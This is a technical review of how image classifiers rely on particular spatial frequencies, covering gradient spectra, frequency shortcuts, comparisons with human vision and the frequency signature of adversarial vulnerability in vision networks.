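The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The second step holds because applying the same unitary transform to both sides leaves this sum unchanged. The entries of $Fg$ therefore give the change in loss per unit of each wave, just as the entries of $g$ give the change per unit of each pixel.

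If the transform stretched some waves more than others, applying it to $g$ would give the wrong gradient. Suppose it recorded one wave at twice its true strength. A change of one recorded unit would then be only half a real unit, so the correct gradient for that wave would be half as large. Applying the transform to $g$ would double the gradient instead of halving it, making the result four times too large and its square sixteen times too large.

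To summarise the result, the team averages the gradient over the three colours, transforms it and squares the strength of each wave. They add up the squares on a ring of radius $k$ around zero frequency and divide by the total:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{\text{radius } k} |Fg|^2}{\sum_{\text{radius} \ge 1} |Fg|^2}.$$

Averaging $P_k$ over 1,000 validation images gives a curve of the share of the network's sensitivity at each frequency. Computing this curve takes 1,000 forward and backward passes, while the CIFAR-10 heat map takes half a million classifications. However, the developer needs access to the network's weights.

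Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies and SVHN networks to low ones. Heat maps of these networks broadly agreed with the curves. Most ImageNet networks were sensitive over a wide range with a peak in the middle, although the InceptionV3 design was more sensitive to low frequencies. A developer therefore could not compare every classifier against a single healthy profile.

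Larger rings contain more waves, which affects the shape of the curve. The ring of radius 10 has about ten times as many waves as the ring of radius 1, so even a gradient with equal power in every wave would make the classifier appear to rely more on high frequencies. This could exaggerate the CIFAR-10 result, but it cannot explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because their images are the same size.

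Dividing by the total also discards the size of the gradient. A classifier with gradient power of 9 at low frequencies and 1 at high frequencies has the same 10% high-frequency share as one with 900 and 100, but the same small wave changes the second classifier's loss ten times as much. Averaging over colours also loses information, because opposite effects in two colour channels cancel. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of the large waves used in a heat map.

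### Comparing networks with people

Hearing researchers developed critical-band masking to find which sound frequencies a listener relies on. If noise in one band makes a sound hard to recognise, the listener was using that band. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) gave the same visual version of the test to 14 people and 76 networks.

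They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bear, car and chair, converted them to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20%. They left some images without noise and added random noise to the rest in one of seven frequency bands, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The noise had four strengths, each double the one before.

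For each band, the team found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. The less noise needed to cause this drop, the more sensitive the observer is to that band. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and called it the observer's channel. Its peak is the frequency of greatest sensitivity, and its width at half height is the bandwidth.

The human channel was one octave wide with its peak near 40 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found a similar width for recognising letters and simple striped patterns. The paper summarises the networks' channels as two to four times as wide as the human channel. Noise at very low or very high frequencies can therefore make a network misclassify an image that a person recognises without difficulty.

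The networks' channel widths ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 6.0, for an adversarially trained network. The 6.0 figure is doubtful because the paper's appendix lists that network among those excluded from the test. The human width of 1.00 octave comes from a curve fitted to everyone's averaged results. When the team fitted a curve to each person separately, the average was 1.43 octaves, which would put the narrowest network at 1.6 times the human width. The noise bands were an octave wide, so the test could not precisely measure a channel much narrower than that. All the networks had wider channels than people on either human estimate.

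Testing all 76 networks took four to five hours on one graphics processor, or about four minutes each. However, the 50% accuracy threshold makes the method unsuitable for weak classifiers. Subramanian and colleagues left out 12 of the 88 available networks because they scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast images even without noise. If a network starts just above 50%, a little noise in any band can push it below the threshold, which could make its channel look wide. The team suggests measuring accuracy relative to each network's score without noise, and reports very similar channels on the networks where they tried this.

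### Sharing credit among bands

Filtering one band at a time misses interactions between bands. In the four-pixel example, removing the alternating pattern does the first classifier no harm only because the uniform shift is still there. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) therefore tests every combination of bands. Its method, I-ASIDE, divides the credit among the bands using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members.

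For a set of bands $S$, let $x_S$ be the image with only those bands, and $x_\emptyset$ the image with none. If $Q(y|x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the value of the set is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(y|x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[\log Q(y|x_\emptyset)].$$

The credit for band $i$ is the average gain from adding it to the other bands. With $M$ bands in all,

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

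The weights make this equal to the gain from adding band $i$, averaged over every possible order of adding the bands.

Suppose an image is split into two bands, low and high, and a classifier with 32 classes gives the correct label a probability of 1/32 on a blank image. The probability rises to 1/8 with the low band, 1/16 with the high band and 1/2 with both. The value is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises, which is 2 for the low band, 1 for the high band and 4 for both. The low band adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, when it raises the value from 1 to 4, so its credit is the average, 2.5. The high band adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its credit is 1.5. The credits add up to 4, the value of the whole image.

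A band's fair share may not show whether the classifier can do without it. Suppose that either of two bands alone is worth 4 and the pair is also worth 4. Whichever band comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2 when averaged over both orders. If instead either band alone is worth nothing and the pair is worth 4, the first adds nothing and the second adds 4, so each again gets 2. The classifier could lose either band without harm in the first case, but would lose the full 4 in the second. A developer who wants to know what happens when blur removes the high frequencies should look at the values of the combinations as well as the shares.

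Luo and colleagues used eight frequency bands and 200 images. Eight bands have 256 combinations, so this takes about 51,000 classifications. Each extra band doubles that number, and sixteen bands would need 65,536 combinations per image. The method therefore cannot locate narrow frequency ranges as a heat map can.

The measurement also needs a replacement for any missing band. The team tried zeros, random noise and the same band from another image, reported similar results, and used zeros. Taking the band from another image keeps the overall spectrum more natural, but it may bring in evidence for the wrong class.

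To compare networks, Luo and colleagues subtract the smallest of the eight credits from each one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The least important band therefore always scores zero, even if the classifier relies on it. With only two bands, this would turn credits of 2.5 and 1.5 into 1 and 0, so the example above uses the original values. Networks with random weights had nearly even profiles, so the unevenness in trained networks comes from training.

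### When the measures disagree

Filtering, noise and gradient tests can give different rankings of the same networks, because a network can be sensitive to frequencies it doesn't need. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty that pushed its gradient towards high frequencies. Under a strong low-pass filter, this network was still more accurate than the ordinary one, scoring 25.1% against 18.6% at radius 5 and 34.5% against 24.9% at radius 7. The ordinary network did slightly better only at radius 11, with 78.1% against 76.4%.

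Different tests also give different results for adversarially trained networks. These networks' gradients are concentrated at low frequencies, and on CIFAR-10 their heat maps show much lower error at high frequencies than those of ordinary networks. Yet Subramanian and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training widened the channel on ImageNet, so that noise in more bands caused errors. This may be partly because a gradient curve shows only the relative share of each frequency, whereas the masking test measures how much noise a network can tolerate. The masking test also used grey, low-contrast images.

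Choosing a measure for convenience is risky because different measures suit different kinds of image degradation. If a camera blurs its images, a low-pass filter is the relevant test because blur removes high frequencies. A noise test is more relevant to electronic noise, which adds disturbances to the image. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering an image and masking it with noise also give different results in people.

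## Finding frequency shortcuts in trained classifiers

A frequency shortcut is a small set of image frequencies that alone is enough for a model to recognise a class. Finding one requires searching the spectrum class by class, and a further test is needed to tell whether the shortcut is harmful.

### Which image frequencies a classifier learns first

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, began with artificial images in which they controlled every frequency. They divided the spectrum into four bands and made four datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from a single band, two contained frequencies from the other three bands, and the fourth contained frequencies from all four. One of the two three-band classes also had a fixed pattern of eight frequencies that the team removed from all other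 classes.

In every dataset, the networks learned to recognise the single-band class first and the class with the fixed pattern second, even when the single band was the highest one. The team concludes that classifiers first learn whichever frequencies best separate the classes, high or low.

The paper contrasts this with regression, where networks fit low frequencies first. The two results do not conflict, because the regression result is about the frequencies of the function being learned.

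The experiment doesn't fully establish which frequencies the networks used. When the class with a single band had the highest one, it was also the only class without low frequencies, so a network could have recognised it by their absence.

The team found a similar pattern in photographs from ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scored each class at each frequency by counting the other classes that were weaker there on average and subtracting the number that were stronger, so scores could range from −9 to 9. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies because of their stripes, while hummingbirds scored low across almost the whole spectrum. In the first 1,200 training steps, the networks had higher precision for zebras, and higher recall for hummingbirds, than for other classes.

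This score requires only the labelled training images, so a developer could compute it before training. However, Wang and colleagues advise against using it to predict which class a network will learn first, and say more work is needed to establish which spectral differences lead to shortcuts.

### Removing one frequency at a time

In *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, the same group (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed finding shortcuts in trained networks by removing frequencies from the images. The shortcuts they found were mostly textures, but the result depended heavily on the order in which they removed the frequencies. The 2023 method avoids this by testing each frequency separately. It removes one frequency from all the images of a class and records how much the network's loss rises. The 5% of frequencies that cause the largest rises form the class's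 dominant frequency map.

The team then filtered every test image to keep only those frequencies. They recorded the true positive rate, the share of the class's images that the network still recognised, and the false positive rate, the share of other images that it wrongly assigned to the class. The table gives both rates as percentages for three classes. The first four rows are for an 18-layer ResNet. AutoAugment and AugMix alter the training images, and stylised training replaces the textures of objects so that the network has to rely more on shape.

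| Network | Zebra (true / false) | Container ship (true / false) | Siamese cat (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
| ResNet18 with AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| ResNet18 with AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| ResNet18 with stylised training | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |
| ResNet50 | 16 / 5 | 70 / 23 | 42 / 4 |
| VGG16 | 6 / 5 | 70 / 42 | 66 / 4 |

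Wang and colleagues considered a class to have a shortcut when both rates were high. The ordinary ResNet18 had shortcuts for zebras and container ships. Changing the training or the network often moved the problem to another class. Stylised training removed both shortcuts but created one for Siamese cats. The larger ResNet50 did not have the zebra shortcut but had one for airliners, with rates of 54% and 22%.

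A high false positive rate is hard to interpret. The stylised network recognised 49 of the 50 filtered Siamese cats, but it also labelled 246 of the 450 other images as Siamese cats. The team takes this as evidence that the network had learned to associate those frequencies with the class. But an image with 95% of its spectrum missing looks nothing like a training photograph, and the network may label such images "Siamese cat" by default.

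The result also depends on the size of the map. The stylised network recognised 74% of the oxen with the top 1% of frequencies, 6% with the top 5%, and 94% with the top 10%. Each larger map contains the smaller ones, so adding frequencies that the method ranked as important first lowered recognition and then raised it. A developer who tested only the 5% map would have missed this shortcut. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists the robustness of the metric for frequency shortcuts as an open question.

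Wang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on images filtered with the stylised network's maps. It recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships, and they conclude that shortcuts can transfer between networks. The cat result fits this explanation, but the ship result doesn't, because the stylised network itself recognised only 6% of the ships filtered with the same map.

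### Horses, tabby cats and fishing vessels

To test whether the shortcuts do harm, the team built a test set of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. They replaced each class with a related one and counted the original class's label as correct. They replaced zebras with horses, which have the same shape without the stripes, Siamese cats with tabby cats, and container ships with fishing vessels.

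The ordinary ResNet18's average true positive rate fell from 92% on ImageNet-10 to 37% on this set, and it labelled only 2 of the 70 horses as zebras. Wang and colleagues conclude that relying on stripes had kept the network from learning the animal's shape. They also argue that shortcuts can make a network appear to generalize when the new images contain the same cue, as with tabby cats and fishing vessels.

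The evidence for both claims is weak. A horse is not a zebra, so not labelling it as one may be correct. Networks without the zebra shortcut also did no better. The stylised network, which recognised only 6% of filtered zebras, labelled none of the horses as zebras. The stylised network, which had no container-ship shortcut, scored highest on fishing vessels, at 64%. On tabby cats it scored 49%, no better than its average over all classes, even though it had by far the strongest Siamese-cat shortcut.

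### Searching for sets of frequencies

Removing one frequency at a time, like filtering one band at a time, misses frequencies that can replace each other. The method is also slow because it tests every frequency separately for every class.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore search for whole sets of frequencies, going from coarse to fine. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the search works as follows:

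1. Divide the spectrum into patches of 56 by 56 frequencies, and add overlapping patches so that a shortcut on a boundary can still fall inside one patch.
2. Choose 60% of the patches at random, remove all other frequencies from a sample of training images, and run the trained network on the result. Record the loss for each class.
3. Repeat this with many random sets, and keep the sets with the lowest loss for each class.
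4. Pick one of the surviving sets at random, divide it into smaller patches and again sample 60% of them. Continue with patches 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2 frequencies wide.
5. Take the best final set for each class and test the network on held-out images that contain only those frequencies.

Six rounds of keeping 60% leave $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum. The network never has to be retrained.

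The new search is much faster than the older method, partly because it computes the losses for all classes in parallel. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, the team estimates that the older method would take 8,500 hours on one graphics processor, based on its running time with ten classes. The new search took 220 hours, or about nine days, which is practical for a check before release but too slow for monitoring a network during training. On CIFAR-10, the time fell from 7.5 hours to half an hour.

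On CIFAR-10, the search tested 1,000 random sets in the first stage and doubled the number in each later stage, reaching 8,000 in the fourth. It was run five times, and the lowest loss for each class levelled off as the number of sets grew. A random search can still overlook a shortcut, so finding nothing does not prove that a class has none.

A class counts as having a shortcut if its true positive rate on the filtered images exceeds a chosen threshold. Such classes appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers, but strong shortcuts were rare. At a threshold of 0.9, only one to three of the 1,000 classes qualified.

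For the class "window screen", the network's true positive rate rose from 0.66 on full images to 0.94 on filtered ones, even though the filter removed about 95% of the spectrum. A window screen is a fine, regular mesh, and a repeating pattern has most of its strength at a few frequencies. Since the mesh defines the object, the network may be using a good cue. Alternatively, the filter may make other pictures look like a mesh too. The threshold cannot rule this out because it uses only the true positive rate, whereas the 2023 study also considered false positives.

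### Good on corruptions, bad on paintings

The team then compared classes with and without shortcuts on several kinds of unfamiliar images. Shortcut classes did better on the noise, blur and weather effects of ImageNet-C. They also did better under a simple adversarial attack, which takes one step in the direction that increases the network's error and changes each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. But they did worse on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

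Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to texture. Most of the shortcuts they found correspond to textures, which remain in test sets that preserve the photographic appearance of objects but not in artistic renditions. A developer who tested only on corrupted images could therefore mistake reliance on a shortcut for robustness.

The comparison doesn't prove that the shortcuts caused either result. A class that a network can recognise from 5% of the spectrum survives a great loss of information, so it might withstand noise and blur for the same reason. To isolate the effect of the shortcut, researchers would have to compare networks that differ only in whether they learned it. They might do this with the augmentation method from *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023), which is built from known shortcut maps.

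The 2023 paper also offers frequency shortcuts as an explanation for texture bias, the reported tendency of ImageNet networks to judge objects by texture more than by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that this bias exists. When they smoothed away texture but preserved edges, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

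Their result does not rule out frequency shortcuts, because texture is not the same as high frequency. The edges that define local shapes also contain high frequencies, so a network could rely on high frequencies whether it uses texture or local shape. In a check on 800 images, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in place.

### Low frequencies in images of texture

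For some tasks, a classifier should learn texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied scans of colorectal tissue, photographs of fabrics, photographs of ground surfaces such as leaves and grass, and a set of real and AI-generated pictures. In these images, fine patterns identify the class, while low frequencies mostly reflect the background, shading and camera.

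The team used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosines, and grouped its frequencies into diagonals from lowest to highest. To measure which frequencies a trained network relied on, they removed one diagonal at a time from the test images and recorded the fall in accuracy. They also trained new networks from scratch with the lowest diagonals removed from both the training and test images.

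They say a network has a low-frequency shortcut if it depends mostly on a few low frequencies and if removing low frequencies from training and testing improves its ordinary accuracy. The second condition makes this definition stricter than the one in the ImageNet search, which only requires that the frequencies be sufficient for recognition. Checking the second condition also requires training a second network, which took one to six hours on one graphics processor.

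All four tasks met both conditions with a ResNet-50. A few low frequencies accounted for most of its decisions, and removing them raised ordinary accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the network relied more evenly on different frequencies and the gain was only 0.6%.

Removing only the first diagonal raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ground surfaces from 69.0% to 76.0%, averaged over six training settings. Removing four raised it to 76.8%. The first diagonal contains one number per colour channel, proportional to the channel's average brightness. Subtracting each image's average colour therefore produced about nine-tenths of the improvement from removing four diagonals. The network had apparently learned to associate surfaces with overall colours that were unreliable even in photographs from the same dataset.

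Across four network designs and three of the datasets, removing low frequencies improved ordinary accuracy in 10 of 12 cases. The two exceptions were vision transformers trained on fabrics. Şirin and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on low frequencies and that the fabric photographs, which show people wearing the clothes, contain more misleading low frequencies. The outcome can also depend on the training settings. With one learning rate, removing three diagonals reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on ground surfaces from 60% to 35%.

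Fog had a much larger effect, because it changes low frequencies most. Even the mildest fog reduced the accuracy of networks trained on full images by as much as 70%. Removing low frequencies in training and testing raised accuracy under fog by up to 40%. But the main test removed low frequencies after adding the fog, so the filter also removed much of the fog before the network received the image. A developer who can filter incoming images would still benefit, but the result does not show how much of the improvement came from learning better features.

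Networks trained without low frequencies learned more useful fine detail, but blur destroys fine detail, so their accuracy on blurred images rose in some cases and fell in others.

### Pretrained models and image size

Foundation models, which developers train on large general collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks, can also have this weakness. Şirin and colleagues trained only a new final layer on such models. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies improved DINOv2, a model with 86 million weights, by up to 1.5% on ordinary images and 4% on corrupted ones. DINOv3, with 840 million weights, depended less on the lowest frequencies, and removing the first few diagonals left its accuracy steady. The accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, dropped sharply.

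Removing the lowest frequencies also affected two models trained on tissue scans differently. Hibou-L kept its accuracy of 90%, but CONCH, which was also trained on text, fell sharply from 82%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 84% on full images and 88% without the low frequencies, which put it within two points of Hibou-L with less than a tenth as many weights.

These tests are less informative than the ones on networks trained from scratch. The foundation models had learned from full images, so a sharp drop could simply mean that the filtered images were unfamiliar. The paper attributes DINOv3's steadiness to its size, but the two DINO models also differ in their training.

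Shrinking the images made networks depend more on the lowest frequency. When the team reduced the ground-surface images from 224 pixels across to 112 and then 56, the accuracy lost by removing the lowest frequency rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. On tissue scans it rose from 24% to 33% and then 35%. Shrinking an image discards its highest frequencies, which contain the fine patterns that these tasks need, but keeps its average colour. Shrinking images to save computing time could therefore be enough to strengthen a shortcut.

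### The harmful band depends on the task

Heavy reliance on low frequencies isn't always a mistake. Şirin and colleagues found it in networks that classify galaxies by shape and satellite images by land use. Removing low frequencies in these tasks lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images by about 1%, so those frequencies contained useful information. It also raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3–7%. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on how often the network will be used on images with such corruptions.

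Low frequencies can also cause a network to misclassify everyday objects. The team trained networks on photographs with four kinds of background, such as autumn scenes and grass, and tested them on photographs with a fifth. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another. These objects have clear shapes, so the problem isn't limited to texture tasks.

A developer cannot identify shortcuts by distrusting one frequency band, because the features that networks use vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks rely most on shape in ordinary photographs, colour in medical images and texture in satellite images. A frequency profile can also warn of a problem with the image rather than the network. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) reports that classifiers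 often did worse on X-rays with unusual spectra.

A frequency shortcut does harm only if the link between the class and the frequencies the classifier relies on breaks in use. Almost any photograph of a window screen will show its mesh, but the average colour of a patch of ground changes with the light and the camera. A developer can search the spectrum to find which frequencies to examine, but the search can't show whether their link to the class will hold.

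## Whether adversarial weakness has a frequency signature

If adversarial weakness always appeared at the same image frequencies, a developer could check for it without running an attack. The usual hypothesis is that it appears at high frequencies, because ordinary networks rely on fine detail that people hardly notice, and an attacker can alter that detail without visibly changing the image.

### The case for high frequencies

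Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the boundary between two classes should usually be furthest away in those directions. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, use this to explain why low frequencies should be safer. Suppose one class of four-pixel strips has a uniform brightness of 0.5 (measured from mid-grey) plus an alternating pattern of strength 0.1, and the other class has values of −0.5 and −0.1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.15 can reverse the alternating pattern but not the brightness, so a classifier that uses only the brightness resists the attack.

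The spectra of real attacks are consistent with this. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in many small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Yin and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the changes that fooled an ordinary network and found them spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, with a far larger share at high frequencies than in photographs. For an adversarially trained network, the changes were concentrated at low frequencies, much as photographs are.

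Li and colleagues compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks, including six ordinary ones and seven with adversarial training. For each network, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They then computed the change's half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of its power lies. Every robust network had a lower half-power frequency than the ordinary ones, and networks with lower values tended to need larger changes.

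They also built hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another from a different class. As they raised the cutoff frequency, the robust networks switched to the class of the low-frequency picture sooner.

One of their networks had learned to treat two images as similar if they evoked similar activity in a mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area that processes images. Fooling it took an average change of 3.09 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.34 for an ordinary network. The half-power frequency fell from 0.44 to 0.32 cycles per pixel, where an even spread over all frequencies would give 0.40. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a related pattern inside networks, where units in robust models prefer frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in a macaque's visual cortex.

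*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) suggests a plausible cause, the small filters that convolutional networks slide across an image. Because of the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter only a few pixels wide responds to a broad range of frequencies, including high ones.

To test this, they hid a different faint signal in the images of each CIFAR-10 class and trained linear networks on those images. All the networks could use a signal hidden at low frequencies. When the signal was at high frequencies, a convolutional network with small filters and three hidden layers scored 98.5%, while a fully connected network of the same depth scored 41.2%, about the same as without any signal. A network with equally small filters that did not reuse them across the image scored 54.7%. Small filters therefore make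 the most difference when the network applies the same ones across the whole image.

### Attacks follow the data and the network

The same experiments also show limits to the hypothesis. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked vision transformers, which use almost no convolutions, and found that successful attacks used lower frequencies than those on a convolutional network of similar accuracy. The attacks still succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of the images, so changing the design had moved the weakness to other frequencies without reducing it. On handwritten digits, which contain little useful high-frequency information, the spectra of the attacks did not differ between designs.

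Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the high-frequency hypothesis came from testing mostly on CIFAR-10. They measured which frequencies of an attack most affected a network's output. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks these were high, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version with smaller images, the most influential frequencies were already low to middle before adversarial training. The difference between datasets remained with another network design, and the team found similar behaviour when they shrank the images.

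The datasets also differed in how much networks needed low frequencies. When the team removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

Results from Li and colleagues support the point about datasets, though they did not set out to test it. Their ordinary network for TinyImageNet had a half-power frequency of 0.32 cycles per pixel, the same as the robust mouse-trained network on CIFAR-10. A developer who used that value as a sign of robustness would have passed an ordinary network. (The two networks also had different designs.)

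The attack can distort the spectrum. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and Maiya and colleagues note that this moves some low-frequency content to high frequencies. For example, a sine-wave gradient becomes a square wave, with about 19% of its power above the original frequency. The team therefore repeated the measurement with a limit on the total size of the change, which does not require taking the sign, and found the same differences between datasets.

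Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, offer a theory of why the data matter. In the simplest case, a linear network gives each wave in the image a weight $v$. Suppose that the waves vary independently, that $\tau$ is the variance of one wave across the training images, and that $v_0$ is the weight that fits the labels best. Training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ then minimises

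$$\tau (v - v_0)^2 + \lambda v^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad v = \frac{v_0}{1 + \lambda/\tau}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a wave with a variance of 1 keeps 99% of its best weight, one with a variance of 0.01 keeps half, and one with a variance of 0.0001 keeps 1%. Since $v$ is also the rate at which the output changes with that wave, the network should be most sensitive to the waves that vary most in its training images, which for photographs are the low frequencies.

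Godfrey and colleagues tested this by training nonlinear convolutional networks on ordinary and high-pass filtered photographs. The networks' sensitivity broadly followed the frequency spectrum of their training images, and stronger weight decay made the match closer. But networks trained on images without low frequencies were still sensitive to the very lowest ones, which the theory does not predict. The predictions could also fail for networks with skip connections.

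The theory does not explain the CIFAR-10 result either. CIFAR-10 photographs have most of their variance at low frequencies, yet Maiya and colleagues found ordinary networks most sensitive to high ones. Part of the reason may be that the best-fitting weight $v_0$ can be large for a faint wave that predicts the label well. A developer therefore can't identify the frequencies where a network is weak from the spectrum of its training images alone.

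### Relying on low frequencies without becoming robust

Defences that remove high frequencies have failed, which suggests that these frequencies are not the only cause of adversarial weakness. Several teams proposed JPEG compression as such a defence because it discards fine detail. Yin and colleagues explain the failure with a heat map of an ordinary network, which showed errors at almost every frequency, so an attacker who cannot use the high ones can use others.

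In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly by training networks only on images passed through a low-pass filter that kept a quarter of the frequencies. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same images after 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (ordinary / attacked) | CIFAR-100 (ordinary / attacked) | TinyImageNet (ordinary / attacked) |
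|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 / 0 | 75.0 / 0 | 60.5 / 0 |
| Low-pass images only | 92.0 / 0.05 | 67.9 / 0 | 55.8 / 0 |
| Adversarial | 82.0 / 51.7 | 54.2 / 27.8 | 46.6 / 23.3 |

The networks trained on low-pass images relied on low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the same filter barely affected their accuracy (91.5%) but cut the ordinary network's to 46.7%. Yet they had no resistance to the attack, which shifted towards the frequencies they used.

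Low frequencies are safer only where the difference between the classes is large compared with the change the attacker may make. If the two classes of four-pixel strips have a brightness of 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, shifting every pixel by 0.15 toward the other class reverses the answer of a classifier that uses only brightness.

Adversarial training also seems to change what a network learns from low frequencies. Under a harsher filter that kept only a sixteenth of the frequencies, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 57.8%, although it had not been trained on filtered images. The network trained on low-pass images scored 45.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on shape.

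Li and colleagues, by contrast, present blurring the input as a defence. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues measured the smallest change that fools a network, while Huang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Fooling a network can require twice as large a change as before, yet the network can still fail at that limit. Even for the mouse-trained network, 8 levels is about three standard deviations above the average change needed to fool it.

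Another network in the same study gained robustness with hardly any shift in frequency. It had learned both to classify images and to predict activity in a monkey's visual cortex. The average change needed to fool it was 37% larger than for its ordinary counterpart, but its half-power frequency was only slightly lower, at 0.306 cycles per pixel compared with 0.316. Li and colleagues suspect that the monkey data encode other robust features. They also caution that a simple division into low and high frequencies describes robustness less accurately for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

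Frequency shortcuts do not point to the weak classes either, since the ImageNet classes with shortcuts withstood a simple attack better than the others.

### Separating frequency from robustness

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of cause and effect in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with seven networks trained both to classify photographs and to match human brain scans, each from a different region along the brain's object-recognition pathway. Earlier work had found that networks matched to later regions resisted attacks better.

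The team attacked these networks and three controls, and compared the spectrum of the changes that fooled them with the spectrum for an unguided network. They calculated rank correlations between the shift in each frequency band and the gain in robustness. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the highest band, 56 to 112 cycles, as the high-frequency hypothesis predicts. It was strongest, at 0.98, between 28 and 56 cycles, the band that Subramanian and colleagues had found people use to recognise objects. But it was −0.67 between 7 and 14 cycles, so the correlation did not fall steadily as frequency rose.

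Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on particular bands, without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left the chosen band intact and scrambled the phase of the waves outside it, which shifts each wave to a random position without changing its strength. They tested the networks on unaltered photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They trained five networks for each condition and checked that reliance on the chosen band had increased.

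Networks pushed towards the human band became less robust, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Networks pushed towards low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Their spectra shifted much further than those of the brain-guided networks, but they gained much less robustness. Networks pushed towards both bands at once had spectra closer to those of the brain-guided networks, but they were less robust than ordinary ones.

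Low frequencies had some effect on robustness. Scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles during training reduced robustness more than scrambling only the human band. But reliance on low frequencies could not explain most of the benefit of brain guidance. The team suggests that the shift in frequency is a by-product of learning more human-like representations. They acknowledge that altering training images may be a poor substitute for the frequency preferences built into biological neurons, so another way of imposing the bias might work better.

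A warning signal has to keep working when developers change how they train networks, even if it isn't a cause of the weakness. A score based on the human band would have ranked the brain-guided networks by robustness almost perfectly, but it would have rated the networks trained to rely on that band as more robust than ordinary ones when they were less robust.

### Fine detail that misleads without an attacker

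High-frequency detail can also cause networks to misclassify unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by which of two 50-layer ResNets classified them correctly. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training.

| Set | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | right | right | 33,071 |
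| Spurious | right | wrong | 5,002 |
| Jammed | wrong | right | 2,140 |
| Uninformative | wrong | wrong | 9,787 |

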